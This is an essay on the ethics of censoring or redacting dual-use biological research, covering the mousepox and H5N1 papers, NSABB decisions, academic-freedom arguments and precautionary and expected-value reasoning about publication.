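# Is it right to censor science to prevent pandemics? The arguments of bioethicists and philosophers

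## What is the dual-use dilemma, and what counts as censorship?

Biologists who study how an infection spreads, or how it gets past the immune system, usually want to stop it, but some of what they learn would also help someone start an epidemic. The dual-use dilemma is the choice they face about whether to do, or to publish, well-intentioned research that others could use for serious harm as well as for good. (Here "dual use" means harmful and beneficial, rather than the older sense of military and civilian.) The subject came to prominence in 2001, when someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people, and critics began to ask whether scientific journals were printing instructions for weapons. Philosophers joined the debate late, and Michael Selgelid (2009) pointed out in *Governance of dual-use research* that scientists and security experts had done most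 of the debating, although when a finding is too dangerous to share is a moral question.

A more exact definition comes from the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*. On Douglas's account the problem arises when three conditions hold:

1. An agent is choosing whether to pursue a project or policy that is likely to create new scientific knowledge, or to spread existing knowledge more widely.
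2. People could use that knowledge in morally desirable ways and in morally undesirable ones.
3. The risk of misuse is serious enough to make it unclear whether the agent may go ahead.

The third condition excludes the most cases, because nearly everything meets the second. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, makes the same point about research in general. Policy-makers therefore use a narrower term, "dual-use research of concern", for work whose misuse would have exceptionally severe consequences. Douglas measures the seriousness of a risk by combining how bad the misuse would be with how likely it is, so even a remote chance of a pandemic can qualify. The balance can also depend on other considerations, such as whether the knowledge is valuable in itself or whether the agent has made promises about the work.

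Douglas prefers "problem" to "dilemma". In moral philosophy, a genuine dilemma is a choice in which the agent cannot avoid acting wrongly. An editor facing one would do wrong by either publishing or rejecting the paper, and better evidence about the risk would not change that. It is not clear that dual-use cases are like this, and there may well be a right answer that is hard to find. Most writers keep "dilemma" in the everyday sense of a hard choice.

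The definition also does not specify who is choosing, who could be a scientist with a result, an editor with a manuscript or a government considering a law. The choice could concern one study or a general rule.

### The papers that began the debate

Four publications come up in almost every discussion. In 2001 Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice reported that they had unexpectedly produced a strain of mousepox that overcame vaccination. According to Nicholas Evans's *Dual-use decision making* (2015), the strain killed all the vaccinated mice and 60 percent of those with genetic resistance. Mousepox does not threaten people, but it is closely related to smallpox, against which vaccination was the main defence.

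In 2002 a team in New York State announced that it had made working poliovirus without starting from a natural sample. This raised fears that others might make smallpox or Ebola in a similar way, and the scientists said they had meant their work as a warning of such dangers. Another paper published that year showed how, and how well, a smallpox protein defeats the human immune system. That could help in designing medicines, but it might also suggest ways to make the related virus used in the smallpox vaccine more virulent. In 2005 researchers reconstructed the influenza virus that had killed between 20 and 100 million people in 1918–19. They hoped the work would lead to better drugs and vaccines against pandemic flu, but critics worried that the virus could be used as a weapon.

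Some of those critics, as Selgelid recounts, thought the experiments should never have been done, while others would have accepted publication without the methods. The scientists and editors replied that publication alerted their colleagues to the need for new defences, and that other laboratories cannot check a result without knowing the methods. The need to check results is a good reason to publish the methods, but it doesn't address the objection that the experiments should never have been done.

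By the time of the 1918 paper, the US government had an expert panel for such questions, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Its members voted unanimously for publication. The editor-in-chief of *Science* then wrote that the journal would have printed the paper even if they had voted against it.

### The bird flu papers

The board's hardest case came in 2011. H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it kills a large share of diagnosed patients. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, an ethics paper from 2013, cites 577 confirmed human cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal. The virologist Peter Palese objected that such counts miss mild infections and so exaggerate the death rate. Others defended a death rate of 30 to 80 percent. Whatever the true rate, the virus had not caused a pandemic because it did not pass easily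 from one person to another.

Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted to know whether H5N1 bird flu could evolve to spread through the air between mammals. Both produced H5N1 viruses that spread this way between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. This was gain-of-function research, which aims or is expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. Until then, nobody had been sure that H5N1 could spread between mammals through the air. But Fouchier also called the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

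Fouchier had submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*. In December 2011 the NSABB unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members called this recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences, in an official statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Gerald Epstein explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025) that the board could only advise the journals and had no legal power over publication.

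US officials also said they were working on a secure system for giving the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them, such as laboratories that watch for dangerous strains. The journals' cooperation depended on this, according to Murdock and Koepsell (2014), in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. But the 22 participants at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012 concluded that no such system existed and that nobody could build one quickly. They also said that knowledgeable scientists could work out the omitted parts anyway, because the methods were not new. They favoured full publication, after a safety review and an effort to explain the work to the public.

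In late March the NSABB met again, reviewed revised manuscripts and unpublished data, received a classified briefing, and changed its advice. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend communicating the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations they described did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne. They also accepted the main benefits that supporters claimed, better surveillance of viruses in nature and better decisions about vaccines, and they worried that secrecy would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data could immediately be used to cause harm. They also doubted the benefits, because evolution in the wild might take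 a different path from the one in the laboratory, and looking for these particular mutations could then distract from more important ones. They thought existing surveillance was too slow anyway to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. Critics outside the board made similar points, and Selgelid reports that some argued the studies might help someone make a weapon capable of killing millions or possibly billions.

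*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after a delay while the Dutch government dealt with an export licence for the manuscript.

It is tempting to treat the reversal as a verdict against redaction, and I think that would be a mistake.

Both the manuscripts and the information available to the board had changed. Practicality also mattered. In the 2012 news report *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Ken Berns said that "they couldn't make redaction work" because no agency would take on the job of passing the details to those who needed them. Even the majority wanted the authors to leave out anything that would enable a virus both lethal and airborne, and the board urged the government to create a way to share such details in future cases.

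In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues also agreed to pause experiments that made H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They planned to pause for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. It didn't require them to withhold findings, so both papers came out while it was still in force.

### Five ways to withhold a finding

Selgelid applies the word "censorship" to scientists who hold back their own results as well as to governments that suppress other people's. This is wider than ordinary usage, and it covers acts that have little in common beyond the withholding:

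- An author keeps quiet, and nobody outside the laboratory learns the result.
- An editor rejects the paper. The author can still try elsewhere, and preprint servers, where biologists post papers before any review, have made that easy.
- The author and the journal publish a redacted version, with the main finding but without the details needed to repeat the work.
- Someone holds the full details and releases them only to readers who pass a check.
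- A government classifies the research, which puts the force of law behind the secrecy.

At least one paper has been redacted since the bird flu affair. A California team reported a new botulinum toxin that available antidotes apparently could not neutralise, and the published paper left out the toxin's genetic sequence. David Resnik (2024), in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, says the researchers chose to withhold it; Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, say the journal did, promising to keep the data confidential until there was an antidote. Later work showed that existing antidotes did neutralise the toxin. Imperiale and Casadevall, both former NSABB members, think withholding the sequence was responsible given what people knew at the time, but they note that it kept other laboratories from checking the claim or starting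 on a remedy, which would have mattered a great deal had the threat been real.

An argument against one form of withholding may not apply to another. If governments should not interfere with what scientists publish, that rules out state censorship, but, as Douglas observes, it doesn't help a scientist who is legally free to publish decide whether to do so. The complaint that nobody can replicate a redacted paper is much weaker if qualified laboratories can get the full version. The Geneva group objected to redaction because the plan relied on a secure channel to preserve the benefits, and no such channel existed. That objection alone would not show that an editor should print a paper with no benefits worth preserving.

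### Secrecy in physics, openness in biology

Physicists faced this problem first. When it became clear that a nuclear chain reaction might make a bomb possible, Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their results secret, hoping that nobody would then build one. Other physicists made similar discoveries and published them, and the United States went on to develop and use atomic bombs. The episode shows that voluntary secrecy is weak when several groups are close to the same result and some of them will not join in. Szilard never persuaded everyone who could make the discovery to keep it secret, so the episode is not evidence that secrecy would fail if they all did.

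Governments later took over, and they now usually classify nuclear discoveries with implications for weapons, whereas biologists have traditionally shared everything. Selgelid finds the contrast uncomfortable, because biological weapons are cheaper and easier to make than nuclear ones and much of the relevant information is already in print. The availability of that information makes the threat more serious, but it also limits how much protection withholding any single finding can provide.

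American policy on university science dates from 1985, when the Reagan administration, worried that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology, issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Such research is to stay unrestricted as far as possible, and where national security requires control, the government is to classify it. Agencies must consider classifying a project before they fund it, and must review their grants periodically. They may not restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". The Los Angeles Times' *President Orders Less Secrecy on Government Research Data*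 said at the time that the wording seemed aimed at labels such as "sensitive", which officials had used to keep foreigners away from unclassified research. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes the directive as still current, but sees signs that the government may narrow it for projects or collaborators that pose elevated security risks.

Classifying the bird flu research was impractical because the researchers had done the work in open laboratories. Imperiale and Casadevall conclude that redaction was not an option either, short of invoking export controls. They are right that the directive prevented agencies from otherwise imposing redaction, but it did not stop them from requesting it. The oversight policy that the government issued in March 2012 distinguishes requests from compulsion. If an agency cannot otherwise reduce the risk enough, it may request voluntary redaction, classify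 the research, or refuse to fund it.

Partial withholding depends largely on authors and editors. In 2003, after the mousepox, polio and smallpox-protein papers, a group of editors and authors published a joint statement in *Science*, *Nature*, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and the journals of the American Society for Microbiology. They agreed to screen submissions for safety and security, and said that if the harm of publication outweighed the potential benefit to society, "the paper should be modified or not published". Critics doubt that scientists have the security knowledge to make that judgment, and the statement binds only the journals that adopted it.

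More recently the US government has turned to the remaining option, refusing to fund the research. A Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), describes a new White House policy that bars federal funding for work that could make pathogens more transmissible and for reviving extinct ones such as the 1918 virus. Under this policy the ferret studies and the 1918 reconstruction could not get federal money today, and the question of whether to publish them would not come up.

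## Do academic freedom and the value of knowledge rule out withholding?

Refusing to fund dangerous experiments helps only if nobody else funds them. Many scientists think it would be wrong in principle to withhold a dangerous result once someone has it. Even Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb, said that secrecy "strikes at the very root of what science is". In *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, Miller and Selgelid (2007) interpret this remark as an appeal to academic freedom and set out the argument behind it.

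### Free inquiry as a human right

The argument has four steps:

1. Freedom of intellectual inquiry is a human right.
2. To inquire freely is, for the most part, to seek the truth by reasoning with other people.
3. So the freedom to seek the truth by reasoning with others is a human right.
4. Universities are the institutions that embody this right, so academics should be free to pursue their inquiries and to share what they find.

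The second step extends the right to cover communication. Otherwise, a government could let scientists think and experiment as they pleased, forbid them to tell anyone the results, and still claim to have respected their freedom. The right belongs to each individual, but exercising it requires other people, because inquiry involves discussion and testing by others.

Free inquiry is a human right, so it can override collective goals, including national economic ones. Miller and Selgelid compare academics with judges. The High Court of Australia was entitled to recognise Aboriginal land rights in the Mabo case even if the decision harmed the economy. Similarly, an Australian academic who studies politics in China or Indonesia is entitled to publish even if this damages diplomatic relations.

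The argument protects that academic better than it protects the methods section of a virology paper. Reasoning with others requires colleagues who can examine the work, but it doesn't obviously require an unlimited readership. If qualified laboratories could get the full version of a redacted paper, its authors would still be seeking the truth with others. A right to tell everyone everything follows from free inquiry only with a further premise, perhaps that nobody can know in advance who will have something to contribute.

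Miller and Selgelid think other human rights, notably the right to life, can override the right to academic freedom. In their view, a scientist's duty to share findings could give way in a war, in a pandemic or when a terrorist attack is possible. They expect such exceptions to be rare in academic life as a whole, but they treat synthetic biology and related fields as a special case because misuse could kill so many people.

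Even there, they want a specific justification for each act of censorship. The censor must show a high risk that terrorists would misuse the particular project's results, for instance because the project produced a virulent, easily transmissible pathogen that someone could readily turn into a weapon. It is not enough that the paper comes from a worrying field, because they hold that free inquiry gives way only where it conflicts with the right to life, and a harmless paper about smallpox doesn't endanger anyone just because a different paper about smallpox would. They add that liberal democracies presume against government restrictions on human rights, even those meant to protect other human rights, so an official who invokes the right to life must still justify the restriction.

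Publication is therefore the default. Resnik (2020), in *Balancing Transparency and Security*, a presentation to the NSABB, put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. Some countries have a similar presumption in law or policy, and *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* cites the American directive of 1985 and the freedom of research in Germany's Basic Law. But a burden of proof is of little use unless we know how much proof is enough. If a restriction required certainty that someone would misuse the finding, nobody could justify one before an attack.

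### An imaginary discovery

To show that censorship is sometimes right, Miller and Selgelid imagine a researcher who finds, perhaps by accident, an easy way to make a microbe as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox. They would withhold the discovery from publication at least until a vaccine or treatment was widely available, though the scientists needed to develop one could learn the details in confidence. Publishing at once would bet humanity's safety on no person or group having the capacity, opportunity and motive to use the discovery. They call it "frankly, indefensible" to publish when the danger is clear and present, many people would die, and the harm would far exceed the good.

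This argument counts against anyone who thinks publication is always right. They could reject it only by ranking openness above every other good, including a very large number of lives. It applies to authors and editors as much as to governments, since the reason for withholding is the same whoever holds the manuscript.

But the example is persuasive because it stipulates that the method is easy, the disease is untreatable, and publication would do far more harm than good. In real cases, people disagree about those points. Anyone who wanted to apply the mousepox finding to smallpox would need the smallpox virus, which officially exists in only two secure facilities. The new botulinum toxin seemed untreatable until other scientists found that existing antidotes worked. Most of the NSABB eventually decided that the ferret papers did not describe a virus both highly lethal and airborne. So one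 can accept everything Miller and Selgelid say about the imaginary discovery and still think that every paper in the debate so far should have appeared in full.

Ian Ramshaw, one of the mousepox researchers, objects instead that censorship comes too late, because the literature already contains more than enough for anyone determined to cause great harm. Miller and Selgelid reply that perhaps nobody has yet published anything as dangerous as their imaginary discovery. They also think it matters whether information is scattered or assembled. Many people would object to a book that collected the dangerous studies and explained how to use them as weapons, even though every fact in it was already public. They admit that others might want such a book so that scientists would know what to defend against.

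More laboratory work would not settle these disagreements. Casadevall and Shenk (2012) observed that the two sides in the bird flu dispute differed in their beliefs, principles and judgments, and were unsure how valuable or dangerous the missing details were.

### Does science need openness to progress?

Defenders of the mousepox and polio papers also argued that scientists need to be able to replicate results, and that a discovery in one field may turn out to matter in another that its discoverers never thought about. If secrecy slows medical research, it can also lead to deaths.

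Miller and Selgelid point out that science has progressed rapidly without ever being completely open. Nuclear physicists have long worked under censorship, and companies in science-based industries keep trade secrets, so perfect openness can't be essential to progress. But they doubt how much this proves. Progress may still depend on science being mostly open, and nuclear physics itself arguably rested on work that Einstein and others had published freely. Science might also have advanced further with fewer secrets. Still, they conclude that progress is one aim among several, and that a very small sacrifice of it can be worth making for an enormous gain in public health or security.

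Trade secrets look like an especially weak counterexample. As Resnik notes in *Some recent challenges to openness and freedom in scientific publication*, many become public when the product goes on sale or a competitor works them out, and a patent application puts an invention on the public record. Some companies' attempts to suppress results for longer are alarming. In 1995 the drug company Boots made Betty Dong, a pharmacologist at the University of California, San Francisco, withdraw a paper that a leading medical journal had already accepted. Dong had found that the company's thyroid drug was no better than cheaper versions, and that switching could save American patients millions of dollars a year. The paper came out two years later. Boots had a commercial motive that a biosecurity official would not have, but the case shows how someone with the power to withhold a finding can use that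 power for their own benefit.

Nicholas Evans is less troubled by the costs of secrecy. His *Great Expectations* (2013) argues that appeals to scientific freedom and progress are not sufficient reason to reject at least partial censorship of the H5N1 papers. The Manhattan Project is again an example. Its scientists needed new knowledge in fields from metallurgy to early computing, and they reliably produced it inside a classified community. But many people in that community could check one another's work, so the example supports sharing details with a vetted group much more than it supports withholding them from everyone.

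Evans thinks a vetted group would be enough for replication. A small group is also safer, because every laboratory that repeats the experiment creates another chance for the virus to escape. This is a strong reply, but it depends on a system for vetting people, and none existed in 2012.

Evans's answer to the point about unexpected fields is less convincing. Evans suggests that we could judge who needs access to the H5N1 studies much as funding bodies already judge where good research is likely to come from. But a funding body chooses among proposals it has received. Someone controlling access to a paper's details would have to guess which researchers in unrelated fields might one day find them useful, and those researchers might not know to ask.

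Scientists also publish to get credit for being first. Evans doubts that status could justify risking a pandemic, and adds that an attack using published work would badly damage biology's reputation. Miller and Selgelid take the incentive more seriously. They argue that if careers depend on publications, censorship could discourage good work unless scientists got some other reward, and suggest payments or medals.

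Evans argues that progress does not override everything else, since journals already refuse to print the names of research subjects and would do so even if printing them advanced knowledge. The example establishes the principle but is less useful for judging how much withholding would hinder research, because a reader can usually evaluate a clinical trial without knowing who took part, while another laboratory would need the details missing from a redacted virology paper.

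Evans accepts that scientific freedom may also be good for its own sake, but says that it is surely not more valuable than preventing mass casualties. That comparison is too easy, because withholding a paper at best makes a catastrophe less likely. The loss of openness is certain, but the reduction in risk might be large or tiny. Even a small reduction could justify the loss when millions of lives are at stake, but someone has to argue that it does.

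Evans also doubts the remaining claim, that these particular papers would save lives, partly for the reasons the dissenting NSABB members gave, and partly because better surveillance and vaccines depend on public health institutions that many countries lack. A country with good institutions might benefit from the research, while poorer ones would suffer most if the virus got out. Publication wasn't needed to alert people to the danger of bird flu, because the controversy had already alerted the public, and scientists and governments were well aware of it. Evans deliberately leaves aside whether censorship would work in practice, so the paper is best read as removing one objection to withholding. A government or journal would need to know much more before it acted.

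### May scientists ignore how others will use their findings?

Even if governments may not censor scientists, an author still has to decide whether to submit a dangerous manuscript. Douglas calls the view that the state and other outsiders should leave scientists broadly free to choose their aims and methods "scientific libertarianism". "Scientific isolationism" is the further view that people making decisions about science may ignore how others are likely to use the resulting knowledge. If isolationism were true, the author could make that decision without considering misuse.

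Scientists have seldom defended isolationism outright, but Douglas finds it implied in some famous remarks. Oppenheimer said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards. The Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin, writing to *Time* magazine in 1979 about cruise missiles, said that the misuse of knowledge was a matter for politicians, engineers and technologists. Marie Curie said something similar in 1921 when defending research with no obvious use.

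Most of us think that an arms manufacturer should consider what a customer is likely to do with the weapons. We think the same about companies that sell ordinary components someone could build into a weapon, or cleaning products someone could use to make illegal drugs. Manufacturers may reply that they don't intend any misuse and are not directly responsible for it. Douglas accepts that this might weaken their obligation to consider the risk, but denies that it always removes it. Scientific knowledge is also a tool that people can use well or badly, so we should presume that the same applies to scientists.

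A manufacturer can turn away a suspicious customer, but a scientist can't choose who reads a published paper, and so has more reason to think about misuse before publishing. This difference strengthens the comparison, which still shows only that likely uses deserve some thought. A scientist could consider them carefully and decide to publish.

An isolationist might answer that knowledge, unlike a gun, is valuable in itself. Douglas grants this for the sake of argument, but points out that isolationism also needs the claim that this value alone settles whether to pursue or publish the work. That claim doesn't follow. If knowledge is valuable both in itself and for what people can do with it, the natural conclusion is that both kinds of value matter. The uses would be irrelevant only if the value of knowledge in itself overrode nearly everything else, and then we ought to support hospitals,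 schools and social security only insofar as they help science to progress, which hardly anyone believes.

There is a further problem with using the value of knowledge against redaction. A redacted paper does not destroy the knowledge, which its authors and perhaps other laboratories still have, and it gives everyone else the main finding. If understanding nature is good in itself, that is a much better objection to banning an experiment than to leaving out part of its methods. (Scientists may also say that they cannot foresee how others will use a finding, or that someone else would soon publish it anyway, but those are claims about the facts and not about the value of knowledge.)

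### Openness as a duty

An author who decides to keep quiet does not violate anyone's right to publish. To object to such self-censorship on principle, one has to claim that scientists have a duty to be open. *Openness versus Secrecy in Scientific Research* (2005), another paper by Resnik, begins with Einstein's claim that the right to search for the truth implies a duty not to conceal any part of it. Einstein added that restrictions on academic freedom impede "rational judgment and action".

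Taken literally, Einstein's duty would forbid every form of withholding, even redacting a single paragraph. Resnik calls openness one of the most important principles in science, but he thinks there are many good reasons for secrecy, including protecting research participants' privacy and national security. *The Value of Openness in Open Science* similarly concludes, from the philosophy of science, that openness helps us gain knowledge but that the best amount of it is less than the maximum.

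The best argument for such a duty, even a limited one, concerns people outside the laboratory. In his presentation to the NSABB, Resnik said that openness promotes accountability and trust as well as good science. Jasanoff (2006), in *Transparency in Public Science*, explains that this has become more important because governments base more and more of their decisions about health and safety on scientific knowledge. A vetted laboratory can check whether a result is correct, but it can't hold scientists to account on behalf of everyone their work might endanger. This argument counts heavily against classification and against silence by authors, but less against redaction, because the public would still learn that the experiment took place and what it found.

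Openness may also protect people directly. A National Research Council report, quoted by the Center for Effective Government, warned that restrictions would make it harder for society to defend itself against biological threats and would probably weaken security. If so, the right to life does not automatically favour withholding, because secrecy could delay a vaccine and so lead to deaths.

Resnik also doubts that secrecy works. The United States tried to keep its nuclear secrets after the Second World War, but the Soviet Union soon built a bomb through its own research and espionage. The internet has made information much harder to control. Resnik would rather control dangerous materials, but concedes that those for biological weapons are not very difficult to get. He therefore accepts censorship as part of a wider strategy, arguing that keeping a secret for as long as possible is sometimes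 better than not keeping it at all.

For journals and professional associations, Resnik gives conditions under which stopping publication would be justified. The threat must be grave, probable, imminent and preventable, and the paper must have little scientific or social value. These conditions are demanding, and he found it difficult to say whether the mousepox, polio or smallpox-protein papers would meet them. He thought the smallpox-protein paper was probably the most dangerous of the three, but it might also have helped scientists develop better vaccines.

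## When the risk cannot be measured, does precaution favour withholding?

When the NSABB reviewed the bird flu papers, nobody could say how likely someone was to misuse them. Resnik (2013), in *H5N1 Avian Flu Research and the Ethics of Knowledge*, argued that redacted publication would have been reasonable without its practical and legal problems, but that full publication seemed appropriate because of them. David Relman, a board member who had voted against full publication, and Gaymon Bennett, a researcher at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center, wrote replies to the essay.

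### Resnik's case for publishing

The Hastings Center's *The Ethics of Knowledge* (2013) summarises the argument, which has five steps:

1. The strongest reason for a government to restrict publication is to prevent harm to individuals or society.
2. It was nearly impossible to determine how likely the bird flu papers were to cause harm, or how much.
3. Given that uncertainty, the NSABB had no good grounds for recommending a ban.
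4. It could reasonably have recommended either redacted or full publication.
5. Full publication was better, because redaction faced legal and practical problems and might not have reduced the threat of bioterrorism anyway.

Almost everyone in the debate would agree that preventing harm is the best reason for restricting publication. The claim that nobody could determine the harm is more doubtful, because people can know something about a risk without being able to put a number on it. Douglas imagines scientists deciding whether to share some knowledge from nuclear physics or synthetic biology. If there is a clear way to make a weapon with it, and evidence that some group wants such a weapon, misuse is more likely than it would otherwise be. Douglas also compares the scientists to a government deciding whether to let its arms manufacturers sell to rebels in a civil war. The government can't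 predict where the weapons will end up, but few people would say that it may therefore ignore the question. So scientists and editors should try to assess the risk, though their assessment may not be good enough to justify a ban.

The move from uncertainty to rejecting a ban is harder to defend. If nobody knows how much harm a paper will do, it might do almost none or an enormous amount, and the benefits of the bird flu papers were uncertain too, so uncertainty alone is no reason to publish. Resnik also needs either a presumption in favour of openness or a less drastic way to reduce the risk. Redaction would be less drastic, but Resnik rejects it as impractical. That leaves only a ban or full publication, so anyone who opposed the ban because redaction would reduce the risk enough has to reconsider. Someone who relies on the presumption avoids this problem, but has to say how large a possible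 catastrophe the presumption can outweigh.

One legal problem with redaction was that the US government had funded the research, so someone might have obtained the missing details through a Freedom of Information Act request. But legislators could change that law, and a terrorist might be reluctant to file a request with the government. A redaction that failed after two years would also have given other scientists two years to prepare, and Resnik had elsewhere thought such a delay worthwhile. Resnik accepts that full publication does nothing to reduce the danger, and wanted governments, editors and scientists to make redaction workable for future papers.

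### How much precaution?

This argument relies on a version of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for action against serious risks before anyone knows their probability. Resnik's presentation *The Ethics of Gain-of-Function Studies* states it as a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent or reduce risks that are "plausible and serious", or to limit their damage. A step is reasonable if it is proportionate to the severity of the risk, carefully balances the values at stake, and works. A risk is plausible if there is some evidence that it could occur, which excludes what Resnik calls "crazy nightmare scenarios". Applying the rule doesn't require probabilities, but it does require deciding how much public health matters compared with scientific freedom, which Resnik acknowledges is a value judgment.

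Other versions are much stricter. The philosopher Steve Clarke, in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), sorts them by their relation to cost–benefit analysis:

- The Rio Declaration of 1992 tells governments not to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage merely because the science is not fully certain. The equivalent for an editor would be to count the risk of misuse even though nobody has proved it.
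- The Wingspread Statement of 1998 puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. Authors would have to show that their paper was safe, which reverses the usual presumption in favour of publishing.
- A 1994 conference declaration on protecting the seas holds that if the worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about safety is enough to stop an activity. The benefits don't count at all.

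Clarke argues that strong rules like the one in the 1994 declaration contradict themselves. Such a rule would forbid a country short of energy from building nuclear plants, because they might have accidents, from burning more fossil fuel, because that worsens climate change, and from asking its citizens to use less power, because that might cause unrest. Likewise, if scientists avoid the risks of developing a vaccine, people go on dying of the disease. Defenders of strong rules reply that we should consider only risks above some threshold. But a high threshold excludes many of the risks that worried them, a low one brings the contradiction back, and when outcomes are uncertain we usually have no reliable way to choose between the two.

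Clarke thinks people overlook this because they tend to focus on one vivid risk at a time. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and by one estimate this caused an extra 350 road deaths by the end of the year, more than the 266 people who died on the four planes. Clarke worries that calling a problem a "dilemma" worsens this tendency, since it suggests there are only two options.

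In 2011, Frida Kuhlau and colleagues proposed a precautionary principle for dual-use research. It obliges the scientific community to take precautions wherever there is "serious and credible concern" that legitimate life-science research threatens health and security. Clarke finds this too vague to apply. It might mean only that serious risks need serious remedies, which ordinary cost–benefit analysis already implies. It might instead be meant as a reminder to scientists not to ignore misuse, but then we need some reason to think that they do. Douglas suggested one to Clarke, which is that scientists have traditionally denied responsibility for how others use their findings. If the principle means that research must stop until scientists have met every concern, it leads to the same contradictions as other strong rules.

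Resnik's rule avoids the contradictions because balancing competing values includes counting what we lose by withholding. One could object that it adds little to cost–benefit analysis, since a good analyst also looks for proportionate and effective measures. But it does add permission to act when nobody can supply the probabilities, though it leaves whoever applies it to decide how cautious to be.

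### An example with numbers

The usual alternative is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which we calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Resnik illustrates this with made-up figures for an H5N1 paper. Publishing has a 1 in 4 chance of saving 4,000 lives, a 1 in 4 chance of killing 8 people through an accident, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10,000 through misuse. On these figures, the expected number of lives saved is roughly 1,000 higher with full publication than with withholding, and about 400 higher with redaction. But 10,000 deaths is very few for an influenza pandemic. If we change that figure to 10 million and keep the rest, full publication does slightly worse than withholding.

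Resnik's main worry about expected value is that we don't know the probabilities and could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. In another invented example, publishing a paper in full would save 100 lives and add between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000 to the chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people, so the expected deaths range from 1 to 1,000. A redacted version would save 80 lives and add a tenth as much risk. The table gives lives saved minus expected deaths, compared with withholding the paper entirely.

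| Added risk from full publication | Publish in full | Publish redacted | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | +99 | +79.9 | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0 | +70 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −900 | −20 | 0 |

If redaction isn't available, expected value favours publishing when the added risk is below 1 in 100,000 and withholding when it is above. An editor who doesn't know the risk has to average over the estimates, and the high ones dominate the average. Even an editor who gives the lowest estimate a 90 percent chance and the highest a 10 percent chance should expect about 101 deaths, just enough to favour withholding. Underestimating the danger is therefore far worse than overestimating it, which helps explain why Gregory Lewis and colleagues say in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution.

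If redaction works as well as I have assumed, it beats both alternatives whenever the added risk is between about 1 in 450,000 and 1 in 12,500. If it doesn't reduce the risk at all, as Resnik feared, it just loses 20 lives.

**Worst-case reasoning**, which decision theorists call maximin, means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If publishing might lead to 10 million deaths and withholding is safe, an editor following this rule should withhold, even if the added risk is 1 in 10 billion and publication would save 100,000 lives. The editor should also reject publishing a redacted version, because that adds some risk too. Resnik observes that someone who followed this rule would never fly to Washington to give a talk, because the plane might crash, and that the rule would probably forbid all gain-of-function experiments.

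Under **Resnik's rule**, the editor first asks whether the risk is plausible and serious. Ten million deaths is serious, and the risk is plausible if there is some evidence that people could misuse the paper. Redaction is then the natural choice, since it keeps most of the benefit and removes most of the risk. If redaction is unworkable, the rule doesn't settle whether to publish. Resnik would have published the H5N1 papers, but someone who cared more about a small chance of a huge disaster could follow the same rule and withhold them.

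In another chapter of the Rappert and Selgelid collection, Douglas recommends calculating expected values even from poor estimates, at least as a starting point. Everyone should agree that the likelihood of the outcomes matters, as does how good or bad they are, and writing the numbers down may make our biases easier to notice. But there may be good reasons to depart from the result. When the added risk is 1 in 100,000, full publication and withholding have equal expected value, and a risk-averse editor would withhold. The best use of the numbers here seems to be to identify which disagreements would change the decision, though they can't settle what an editor should do with a real manuscript.

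### Precaution in favour of publishing

The example has so far left out the risk that withholding could delay defences. The 100 lives that publication saves could come from a reduction of 1 in 100,000 in the chance of a natural pandemic that would kill 10 million. Both options then involve a small chance of the same catastrophe, so worst-case reasoning no longer favours either.

Lewis and colleagues make a similar point about H5N1 by counting nature among the "bad actors". They argue that publishing the details helps anyone who wants to misuse them, but withholding them "aids" the natural virus by making it harder to monitor and control.

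Publication of the mousepox paper contributed to both a possible defence against modified smallpox and another dangerous experiment. The Australian government thought publication was safer largely because another group might make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. In 2003 a team at St Louis University repeated the experiment to look for a treatment. Infected mice recovered when given a combination of antiviral drugs, and the team hoped this would lead to a treatment for modified smallpox. Miller and Selgelid report that the team then applied the technique to cowpox, which, unlike mousepox, infects people, and that other scientists questioned whether this was wise.

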